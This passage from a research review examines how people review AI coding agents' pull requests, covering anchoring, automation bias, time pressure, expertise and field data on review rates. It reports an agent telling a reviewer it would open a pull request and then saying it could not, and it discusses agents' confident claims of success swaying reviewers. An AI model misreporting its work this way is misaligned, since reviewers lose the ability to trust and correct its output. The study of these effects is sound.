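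Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. ChatGPT had already named 42% of them on average, so these developers added little of their own. They focused on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. In one Java program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. A team that gives every reviewer the same AI review may therefore gain less from adding a second reviewer.

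The finding of no benefit is imprecise. The trial's statistical model is compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. The differences in time and confidence were not significant either, but nothing in the trial suggests that an AI review saves time. Even reviewers who started from the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code.

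Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code themselves before looking at an AI's review. By their figures, a developer working alone finds 50% of the problems and ChatGPT finds 42%. If the two miss problems independently, together they would find 1 − (0.50 × 0.58), or 71%. The real figure would probably be lower, because problems that are hard for one to spot are likely to be hard for the other. It would also depend on developers accepting ChatGPT's points after finishing their own review, and the radiologists' behaviour makes that doubtful. The trial did not test the recommendation, because no group reviewed the code first and then saw the AI's comments.

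Other experiments support the idea that order affects what code reviewers notice. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code that in some cases already carried another reviewer's comment. Those who saw a comment about a type of bug that developers don't normally look for were more likely to find another bug of that type, and no less likely to find bugs of other types.

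A single comment probably leaves a reviewer freer to look for other problems than a typical ChatGPT review, whose eight or nine points can look like a complete list. An agent's description of its change may have either effect. "I changed how the program compares dates" could remind the reviewer to look for other date comparisons, while a long, tidy account of everything the agent checked could make further searching seem pointless.

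### What developers prefer

Developers seem to like having the AI's view early. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) watched ten staff at the Swedish firm WirelessCar each review two real pull requests. An AI assistant gave a summary and a list of possible problems at the start of one review, and only answered questions during the other. The reviewers generally preferred to get the summary and list first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, though some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code.

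The researchers did not measure whether either version led to better reviews. One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Some participants proposed looking for problems themselves first, then asking the AI what they had missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

That preference is weak evidence that an early summary helps, since the radiologists also preferred to see the AI first and were hardly more accurate when they did. But preferences affect whether people will follow a procedure. A reviewer who finds it tiresome to judge first can read the agent's description and then fill in a "first verdict" afterwards.

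### An independent-judgement-first review of one pull request

The invoice case from the start shows how a review of this kind could work.

1. The reviewer reads the task. They open the customer's original bug report and not the pull request, whose title may already include the agent's claim.

2. They write down what they expect and what could go wrong. A customer whose time zone is ahead of the server's should get the last invoice of the month, and so should one whose time zone is behind. Nobody should get the same invoice twice. Other parts of the program that compare dates may have the same fault.

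3. They read the diff with the agent's description hidden, and check it against their list. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied the practice of reading changed tests before the rest of the code. With an agent's patch, the reviewer should at least finish the list first, because the agent's tests reflect its own reading of the task. The reviewer can see the results of continuous integration at this stage, since they don't depend on the agent's account.

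4. They record a verdict, with a rough probability and any doubts. For example, they might write, "60% likely to be right. I haven't confirmed what happens for customers behind the server."

5. They reveal the agent's description and confidence, and check any factual claims they can.

6. They record whether the verdict has changed, and why. "The agent pointed to a test for customers behind the server, and I ran it" is a good reason to raise the 60%. "The agent says it handles this" is a much weaker one.

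Recording a probability lets the reviewer work out how much an unsupported claim should change it. A 60% chance that the patch works means odds of 1.5 to 1. For the agent in the earlier calculation, a confident claim multiplies those odds by 1.25, which raises the probability to 65%. A reviewer who goes from 60% to 90% because the agent wrote "this fixes the bug" has deferred to its confidence. A hedge from the same agent would lower the probability from 60% to 35%. Both calculations assume the agent knows something the reviewer has not already seen in the code, so the right adjustment may be smaller.

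Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure. Steps 4 and 5 follow the order that Fogliato and colleagues gave the radiologists, which nobody seems to have tried on pull requests. The experiments described here did not test writing down expectations beforehand (step 2), hiding an agent's description (step 3) or recording reasons (step 6). Fogliato and colleagues do propose something similar to step 6, having radiologists write down why they disagree with the AI about a critical finding. A team that kept such records could test the procedure by checking whether its reviewers' first or final verdicts better matched the bugs found later.

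Hiding the description also hides useful context. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked developers to design their own process for reviewing an agent's changes across several files. The developers put an overview first, including a guided explanation of the agent's choices, followed by files and then small pieces of code. In a survey of 43 people who watched a video of the result, the overview scored 3.50 out of 5, the lowest of the three stages but above the midpoint. Without an explanation, the invoice reviewer might spend twenty minutes working out that the agent left the server's clock alone because payroll depends on it, which the agent could have explained in one sentence.

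A compromise would be to show the agent's reasons for its design at step 3 and hide only its claims of success. The two are hard to separate in practice, because even a code comment such as "handles all time zones" is a claim of success, and the name of a test can be one too.

The more serious drawback may be that reviewers stick to their first verdict. Suppose the reviewer records "approve" and then reads in the description that the agent did not test customers behind the server. That admission is more useful than any of the agent's confident claims, but a reviewer who behaves like the radiologists will probably let the approval stand. A team could reduce this risk by showing reviewers the agent's doubts and untested cases before they record a verdict, though reviewers might then search only the places the agent mentions.

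The effect on time is unclear. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, but Fogliato and colleagues note that other forms of cognitive forcing have taken people longer. The radiologists also did not have to write a list of expectations, which is extra work.

The procedure also needs a reviewer who has not yet heard the agent's account. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that the developer reviewing an agent's code is often the one who directed its work. That developer may have watched the agent explain and defend its approach for an hour, so hiding the final description from them would achieve little. An independent first verdict would have to come from a colleague who had not followed the conversation.

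## Time pressure, workload and reviewer expertise

A colleague who has not followed the agent's work can take a fresh look at it, but may have many other reviews waiting and may never have seen the code before. People often blame careless approvals on hurry or inexperience, but experiments only partly support each explanation.

Reviewers can be under pressure from a deadline, which limits the time for one item, from a long queue, which divides their attention among many items, or from a hard item, which takes more effort however much time they have. Researchers have mostly studied deadlines.

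### What a visible timer does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines would work, but one treated more of the symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

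In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The only effect of running past the 60 seconds was that the digits turned red. The others had the same 20 minutes but no timers. The table leaves out a group that saw a random mixture of formats. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. A second-best answer earned half marks for accuracy.

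| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, AI first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Over-reliance, AI first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien, AI first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

Among people who saw the AI's recommendation first, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 points (p = 0.008). People with timers had as much time as everyone else, so the feeling of being timed was enough to cause the increase. A dashboard that shows how long each pull request has been waiting might have the same effect on reviewers.

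Relying more on the AI was not obviously a mistake. The timers lowered accuracy by 15 points for people working alone, but by only three for people with the AI. The AI's recommendations would have scored 70%, well above the 51% that people scored alone under time pressure, so it made sense to give its advice more weight. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people followed the best recommendations, so it is unclear whether the timers also made people accept more good advice.

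People also did more work with timers. At the average speeds in the table, someone who saw the AI first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with timers and 16 without. With timers, they would earn about 22 marks instead of 12, but also lose about eight instead of four. If code review followed the same pattern, a team that counts completed reviews would see a large improvement even though bad merges had roughly doubled.

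An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden some of the effect. A team might also keep reviewing hastily after a rushed release, although five-minute blocks are poor evidence about habits that last for weeks.

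### Hurried people may simply look less

Airport security screeners do a similar task when they search X-ray images of bags for weapons. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds for each bag. For half of the bags, the novices could see whether an automated aid, which was right 85% of the time, had detected a threat.

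Average accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. Sensitivity, on a measure closely related to d', fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The shorter time limit reduced performance by about the same amount with and without the aid, so there was no sign that hurried people relied on it more.

The aid's quality may explain why these results differ from the alien experiment. People screening bags were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which the automation was highly reliable. People with plenty of time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the automation alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendations more often and did at least as well as the automation. Rieger and colleagues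 add that earlier experiments like this one used much tighter time limits.

People under pressure may therefore rely on an aid mainly when they need it and it is good. That would be sensible for code reviewers if they knew how good the agent was, but the earlier experiments on feedback found that people are bad at learning this unless someone tells them when the agent was wrong.

In the luggage experiment, hurry mainly changed how people searched. They viewed each image by moving a small window across it, so the researchers could measure how much they uncovered. With less time, they stopped searching sooner in bags without weapons. They also needed more evidence before reporting a threat, so they missed more weapons. The rules may explain some of that shift, because running out of time counted as reporting no threat. A team that merges a change automatically if nobody objects within a day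 has a similar rule.

The researchers had put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. People with ten seconds found the weapon equally well wherever it was, but people with five seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when it was in that quarter. A hurried code reviewer may likewise look mainly where they expect trouble. If they read in the agent's description that it changed a date comparison, they may expect trouble only there.

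Time pressure doesn't necessarily make people feel less sure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports 560 estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, half of them made under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Average confidence was almost the same, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. These are simple averages without a statistical test, and the reliance figure combines responses to good and bad advice. Still, they suggest that rushed reviewers may not notice that their approvals are less reliable.

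### Which step the deadline falls on

When reviewers judge first and see the agent's account afterwards, a deadline can cut short either step. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the time for each step separately in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. The effect of shortening the first step depended on the task, and people tended to stick to their first answers.

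A deadline can reduce reliance on an AI as well as increase it. A reviewer who approves a diff before reading the agent's description is probably more likely to let the approval stand with one minute left than with ten, even if the description mentions an untested case. A team that asks reviewers to judge first should therefore set aside time for a second look after they read the description, because this step is easy to treat as a formality.

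Showing people the AI's advice after they have inspected the work themselves may still protect them from some effects of time pressure. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit worsened performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit worsened performance only for people without the aid.

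The alien experiment gives some support to this. With timers on, over-reliance was 15 points lower among people who answered first than among those who saw the AI first (p = 0.04). But the people who answered first took about a third longer, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Without timers, the two orders did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or over-reliance.

The University of Chicago describes an essay-writing experiment with a different result. People with too little time wrote better essays if they could use a language model from the start. With enough time, people who got the model late, or not at all, did better. Those who began alone also used the extra time to add more arguments that did not overlap with the model's, while those who had the model from the start added very few.

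The tasks may explain the conflict. Someone checking a bag can form a rough opinion in seconds, but someone writing an essay needs material before they can start. A code reviewer could be in either position. A developer who knows the billing code could quickly judge the four changed lines without help, while a newcomer might spend the whole twenty minutes working out what they do. The newcomer's independent first verdict would be little more than a guess, so showing them the agent's explanation first might be worth the risk of anchoring.

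### How much a hurried check is worth

The earlier calculations can show when a hurried reviewer should lean on an agent. Suppose that a reviewer with twenty minutes finds nothing wrong with 80% of working patches and 30% of failing ones. With five minutes, the figures are 70% and 45%. (These invented rates are the same as those used earlier for simple code and for complex code whose bugs reviewers can't see.)

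For the agent whose patches work 35% of the time, confident patches work 40% of the time. If a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong with a confident patch, the chance that it works rises to 64%, but if the reviewer is hurried, it rises only to 51%. The deadline makes the review weaker evidence, and the agent's confidence is no more informative than before. This reviewer should approve fewer patches when rushed, or ask for more time.

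Now suppose 90% of the agent's patches work, so that a confident patch has a 92% chance of working. That chance rises to 95% if a hurried check finds nothing wrong. It falls to 86% if a hurried reviewer thinks they have found a fault, and to 76% if a careful reviewer thinks so. A rushed reviewer would be right to trust this agent more than their own quick impression, provided a bad merge would not do too much harm. That trust should be based on the agent's record, since its confidence raises the chance only from 90% to 92%.

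The alien experiment suggests that people rely more on an AI when they are rushed, which helps if the AI is better than a rushed person. But when a weak agent works on hard tasks, relying on it would let through patches that are more likely to be broken than not. This may be the main danger of time pressure in code review.

### Large changes and long queues

Some reviews are difficult even without a time limit. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. The researchers had added extra bugs to the code. Participants took a median of 84 minutes in total and found a significantly larger share of the bugs in the small change than in the larger ones.

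Baum and colleagues also measured the working memory of 45 of the participants. Working memory is the short-term store people use when they combine pieces of information. People who scored higher were moderately better at finding delocalised defects, which are bugs that are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other bugs. In the invoice case, a second faulty date comparison would be delocalised if it looked correct by itself and failed only because of how another file stored the date.

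No AI took part in this experiment, so deference to an AI did not cause reviewers to miss bugs in the larger changes. An agent that submits a large patch could therefore get more bugs past reviewers without saying anything persuasive. Reviewers may also rely more on the agent's description of a large patch, because they have less evidence of their own. Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions to complex code, which fits either explanation.

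Attention is also uneven within a single change. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) reports that the file-order research by Fregnan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also found more comments on files near the top of a review. Baum and colleagues tested whether a better order for the parts of a change would make reviews more efficient, but their results were inconclusive, perhaps because they recruited fewer people than planned.

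A common recommendation is to keep changes small, which should help with hard items but may make the queue longer. If an agent splits a 600-line patch into ten 60-line patches, each is easier to understand, but the reviewer has ten decisions to make and ten confident descriptions to read. A bug that depends on two of the patches may also be harder to spot, because the reviewer no longer sees its parts together.

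The effect of a queue by itself is less clear. In the alien experiment, everyone had a practically endless queue and the best performer in each group earned a $3 bonus, so the 18-point rise in over-reliance came on top of any effect the queue had. A test of queues would have to give reviewers the same patch and the same amount of time, and vary only how many other patches were waiting.

### The effort of disagreeing

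Reviewers may also accept an AI's work because rejecting it takes more effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some participants also had to correct the figures they flagged.

People who had to type the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. This is over-reliance, but it doesn't look like deference, because the extra step didn't change what the AI said. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised the threshold for flagging an error. Code review has a similar imbalance, since a reviewer can approve a patch with one click but usually has to explain a rejection and may feel obliged to suggest a fix. If the same effect occurs in code review, a button that returned a patch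 with the message "show me a test for this" might prevent more bad merges than a warning about trusting AI.

The experiment also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and offered some people a bonus for accuracy. According to *Bias in the Loop*, neither made a meaningful difference. The early mistakes may have had little effect because people had to spot them unaided, unlike the players in the trivia game. The bonus's lack of effect suggests that telling reviewers to try harder may not help much either.

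Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than anything else, including demographics. Sceptical participants detected more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more incorrect figures.

Making reviewers more sceptical would not necessarily make them better. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more used to reading tables. As with judging first, rejecting more of the AI's output, right or wrong, improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough.

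In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who over-relied less. People mostly stayed in the same group from the first half of the session to the second. The group that over-relied less outperformed both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other group did not outperform both. This comparison is partly circular, because rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers raises a person's score. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers grouped people by the first half and measured their accuracy in the second.

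Personality questions did not reliably predict who would over-rely on the AI. A reviewer's past decisions would probably be a better guide, if the team recorded which approved patches later turned out to be broken. On hard, timed puzzles, people who tended to over-rely were 70% accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's answer and 55% accurate when they saw it first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI's answer first. This exploratory result suggests that a team need not require every reviewer to answer before seeing the AI.

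### What a reviewer can be expert in

All of the alien experiment's participants were beginners, so lack of expertise can't explain why some relied on the AI more than others. Experience could still matter a great deal in code review. A reviewer may know the domain, including programming and the rules for issuing invoices; the codebase, including where else the program compares dates; and the AI tool, including how often "this fixes the bug" has turned out to be false. An engineer with twenty years' experience who joined the company last week may have only domain knowledge. A junior developer may know the AI tool well but have little idea how billing should work.

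Knowledge of the codebase should help most with delocalised defects. Baum and colleagues explain that experienced people can combine details into larger chunks, which leaves more working memory free. They cite an experiment by Crk and colleagues in which brain recordings indicated that experienced programmers had a lower mental load when reading code. A developer who already thinks of all the date comparisons as one mechanism doesn't have to discover the second comparison during the review.

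Knowledge of an agent is useful only if accurate. A developer who has approved hundreds of an agent's patches without hearing which ones failed may know its style well but have little idea how often it makes errors. The developer may then feel like an expert on the agent without having any reason to trust it more or less than before.

### Whether experts are immune

The best evidence on domain experts comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. In their pooled results for clinical decision-support systems, incorrect advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. They listed workload, task complexity and time limits among the conditions that affect automation bias. They also listed features that might reduce it, including up-to-date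 confidence levels shown beside the advice. Showing confidence levels would not help much with several of the coding agents described earlier, because their confidence does not separate correct from incorrect work well enough.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists' experience affects their susceptibility to bad advice. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

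| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Moderate experience helped surprisingly little. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

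Experts can also be sceptical of an AI and still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to radiologists and to doctors with less experience of reading X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while the other doctors did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse regardless of its label.

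This seems to conflict with the greenhouse gas experiment, in which sceptics did better. One possible explanation is that people who generally distrust automation check more, whereas experts who see an AI label think less of the advice but don't look harder at the image. A senior developer who complains about AI-written code may therefore be no safer a reviewer than one who likes it. The checks developers make before approving a patch are better evidence of how safely they review than their opinion of AI.

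Professional developers also appear susceptible, since they narrowed their searches in the trial by Tufano and colleagues. Many of the other developer experiments described earlier used students, whose behavior is a poor guide to that of senior engineers.

The opposite risk is that experts dismiss good advice, as the veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first probably did. Non-experts have this problem too. In the luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In code review, an expert who dismisses an agent's warning about an untested case could do more harm than a beginner who takes it seriously.

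Nobody appears to have tested whether a coding agent's stated confidence sways beginners more than experts. Beginners have less evidence of their own, so the agent's wording can influence them more. But the reviewer most at risk of being misled might be an experienced programmer who is new to the codebase. They can easily read the four changed lines and confidently agree that they are correct, without knowing that the program compares dates somewhere else. A beginner who cannot follow the change may ask for help.

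Testing this would take a larger experiment than the one described earlier, which needed about 1,400 verdicts to detect a ten-point effect of confidence on mistaken approvals. Detecting an effect ten points larger for beginners than for experts would take roughly four times as many verdicts, or 5,600, half of them from senior developers. At ten minutes per verdict, the senior developers would spend a total of over 460 hours reviewing code.

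## What reviewers do and say in real projects

Developers on real projects review far more code than researchers could pay people to review in an experiment. Platforms such as GitHub record who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote and whether the project merged it. These records show how much attention people give to agents' work, but they rarely show whether the code was correct.

### How often a person leaves a trace

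In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a large collection drawn from public GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61%. AI tools alone had reviewed another 23%, and a person had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

People took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as other people's (30.1% versus 30.8%) in the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare them. Subtracting those projects from the total leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests, and a person commented on only 10% of these. Whether a person reviews a pull request seems to depend much more on the project than on who wrote the code.

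Some pull requests that Duma and colleagues classed as unreviewed may have been reviewed. They counted comments, so they missed anyone who read all the code and approved it without commenting. They also included pull requests that projects never merged, which reviewers may have ignored rather than deferred to.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) avoids the second problem by counting only merged changes. Its data come from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review, whether or not they use AI, could produce that pattern.

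Reviewers may check a change less carefully when a colleague's name is on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separates pull requests that an AI submitted alone from those that a person produced with an AI's help. Of the merged pull requests that a person produced with an AI's help, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Merged pull requests from an AI alone received more comments and reviews. The contributor may have checked the code carefully before submitting it. But the contributor could also have trusted the agent, and a maintainer could then have trusted the contributor, in which case both would have approved the change without examining it.

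Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better here, since they have usually heard the agent's account of the work already.

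Agarwal and colleagues also found that review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had dropped to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

### What reviewers write to agents

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each attached to a particular block of changed code. Most involved AI tools reviewing people's code, and only 6,519 involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The paper reports that people exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code, which may reflect extra scrutiny.

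The comment counts include the code author's replies. Conversations averaged about 1.97 comments for agents' code and 1.76 for human-written code. Agents replied to the reviewer in roughly two-thirds of cases, while 49% of the conversations about human-written code went beyond a single comment. The extra length may come from agents replying more often rather than from reviewers pressing harder.

Some of those answers wasted the reviewer's time. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create pull requests. The reviewer caught the false claim easily because the pull request did not exist.

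The content of reviewers' comments changed more than the amount they wrote. Questions and requests for clarification made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code but 17% on agents' code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or naming a weakness rose from 11.7% on human-written code to 32.6% on agents' code. Duma and colleagues found a similar shift, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

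A reviewer who writes "use the customer's time zone here" is hardly deferring to the agent, because the reviewer has formed a view and expects the agent to follow it. But a reviewer who asks fewer questions has fewer chances to discover that the agent misunderstood the task. In the invoice case, asking "Why did you compare these two dates?" could expose an error that an instruction about one line would leave in place.

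Zhong and colleagues also recorded how developers responded when an AI was the reviewer. AI reviewers pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix, without asking anything, in 88% of their comments on human-written code, compared with 31% for human reviewers. Yet projects adopted only 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of the code that people suggested. The AI's assertive manner did not get most of its suggestions adopted, although those suggestions may have been worse. The adoption rate also leaves out cases where a developer accepted the criticism but fixed the problem differently.

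Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests attract more discussion overall. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster on average than people's, but that four of the five agents drew more comments. Agarwal and colleagues also found faster merging but less discussion. Automated comments could explain some of the conflict. AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' work in the projects where Duma and colleagues made their comparison, so a pull request with many comments may have very few from people.

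### Reviewers who approve more over time

If people learn to defer to agents, their approval rates should rise with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this rise among 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

Reviewers approved in 30.1% of the earlier reviews and 36.8% of the later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals, better than a reasonable growth in trust.

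We can't tell from the record alone whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have grown more lenient. The invented figures below illustrate each case, starting with reviewers who approve 50% of working patches and 10% of failing ones.

| | At first | Better agent, same reviewers | Same agent, more lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that work | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Reviewers approve working patches | 50% | 50% | 57% |
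| Reviewers approve failing patches | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Overall approval rate | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Failing patches approved, per 100 reviews | 5 | 3 | 8 or 9 |

Both changes raise the approval rate by seven points, but the first makes the project safer and the second makes it less safe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. All four main agents also received updates during the seven months the study covered.

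The drop in comments also doesn't show whether reviewers became more deferential or the agent improved. Yu and colleagues emphasize that the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers usually have less to say about patches they approve, so a better agent would produce the same correlation. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. It was measured from when the pull request was opened, so the increase probably reflects a longer queue more than slower reading.

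Two comparisons make habituation more plausible. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. And when Yu and colleagues modelled each reviewer separately, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done for 65% of reviewers, but with the calendar date for only 46%. If approval rose only because agents improved, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and teams may also have started giving agents easier work than they gave people.

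Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend towards more human review as the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found. Both could be right. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many merged changes had any human review, mostly after mid-2025, while Yu and colleagues looked at what people decided in earlier reviews. A project can have someone review every change an agent makes while the reviews become more cursory.

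### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

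The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. For every 100 pull requests the company had handled before, it now handled about 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99.

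| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

People at the company therefore wrote more reviews in total, but most of the added code was approved without comment or had no human review. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and by the end of the period they reviewed about 84% of pull requests. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and an automatic approval. That was a management decision, so it doesn't show individual reviewers deferring to an agent.

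Reviewers checked AI-authored changes no less closely than others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments from people, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Review at this company therefore seems to have declined for all code alike because there was more of it to check. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, which would make each one harder to check.

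He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that the company did not merge therefore rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. That rise would not be expected if reviewers had stopped exercising judgement, unless authors were abandoning more of their own work.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-authored change. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers often repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it, and revert counts miss faults that no one has noticed. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so it may have coped better than most would.

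### What happened when Meta showed reviewers an AI's patches

These records are observational, but Meta has run randomised trials on its own engineers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts code to satisfy a reviewer's comment. For example, if a reviewer wrote that a program should check whether an entry exists before using it, the tool would add the check.

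In the first trial, reviewers could see the drafted patches, and reviews took over 5% longer than without them. Meta found that reviewers were spending the extra time checking the patches. In the second trial, the tool showed the patches to the code's author but kept them collapsed on the reviewer's screen, and reviews took no longer than usual.

Meta's reviewers evidently did not accept the AI's code without checking it, which is some evidence against simple deference, although the trials measured time and not whether the checking caught anything. The trials also show how a firm can discourage checking without meaning to. Meta treated the extra time as a harmful side effect and removed it by giving reviewers less to look at. This may be a sensible division of work for patches that the author then inspects, but a firm that did the same with an agent's finished pull requests would remove the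 last check.

Authors were selective too, applying the patch drafted by Meta's best model for 19.7% of the comments that called for a code change. In a test on 206 chosen examples, the same model had reproduced the human engineer's fix exactly 68% of the time. Those examples were unusually clear, so the gap does not necessarily mean that authors turned down good patches.

### What reviewers say they do

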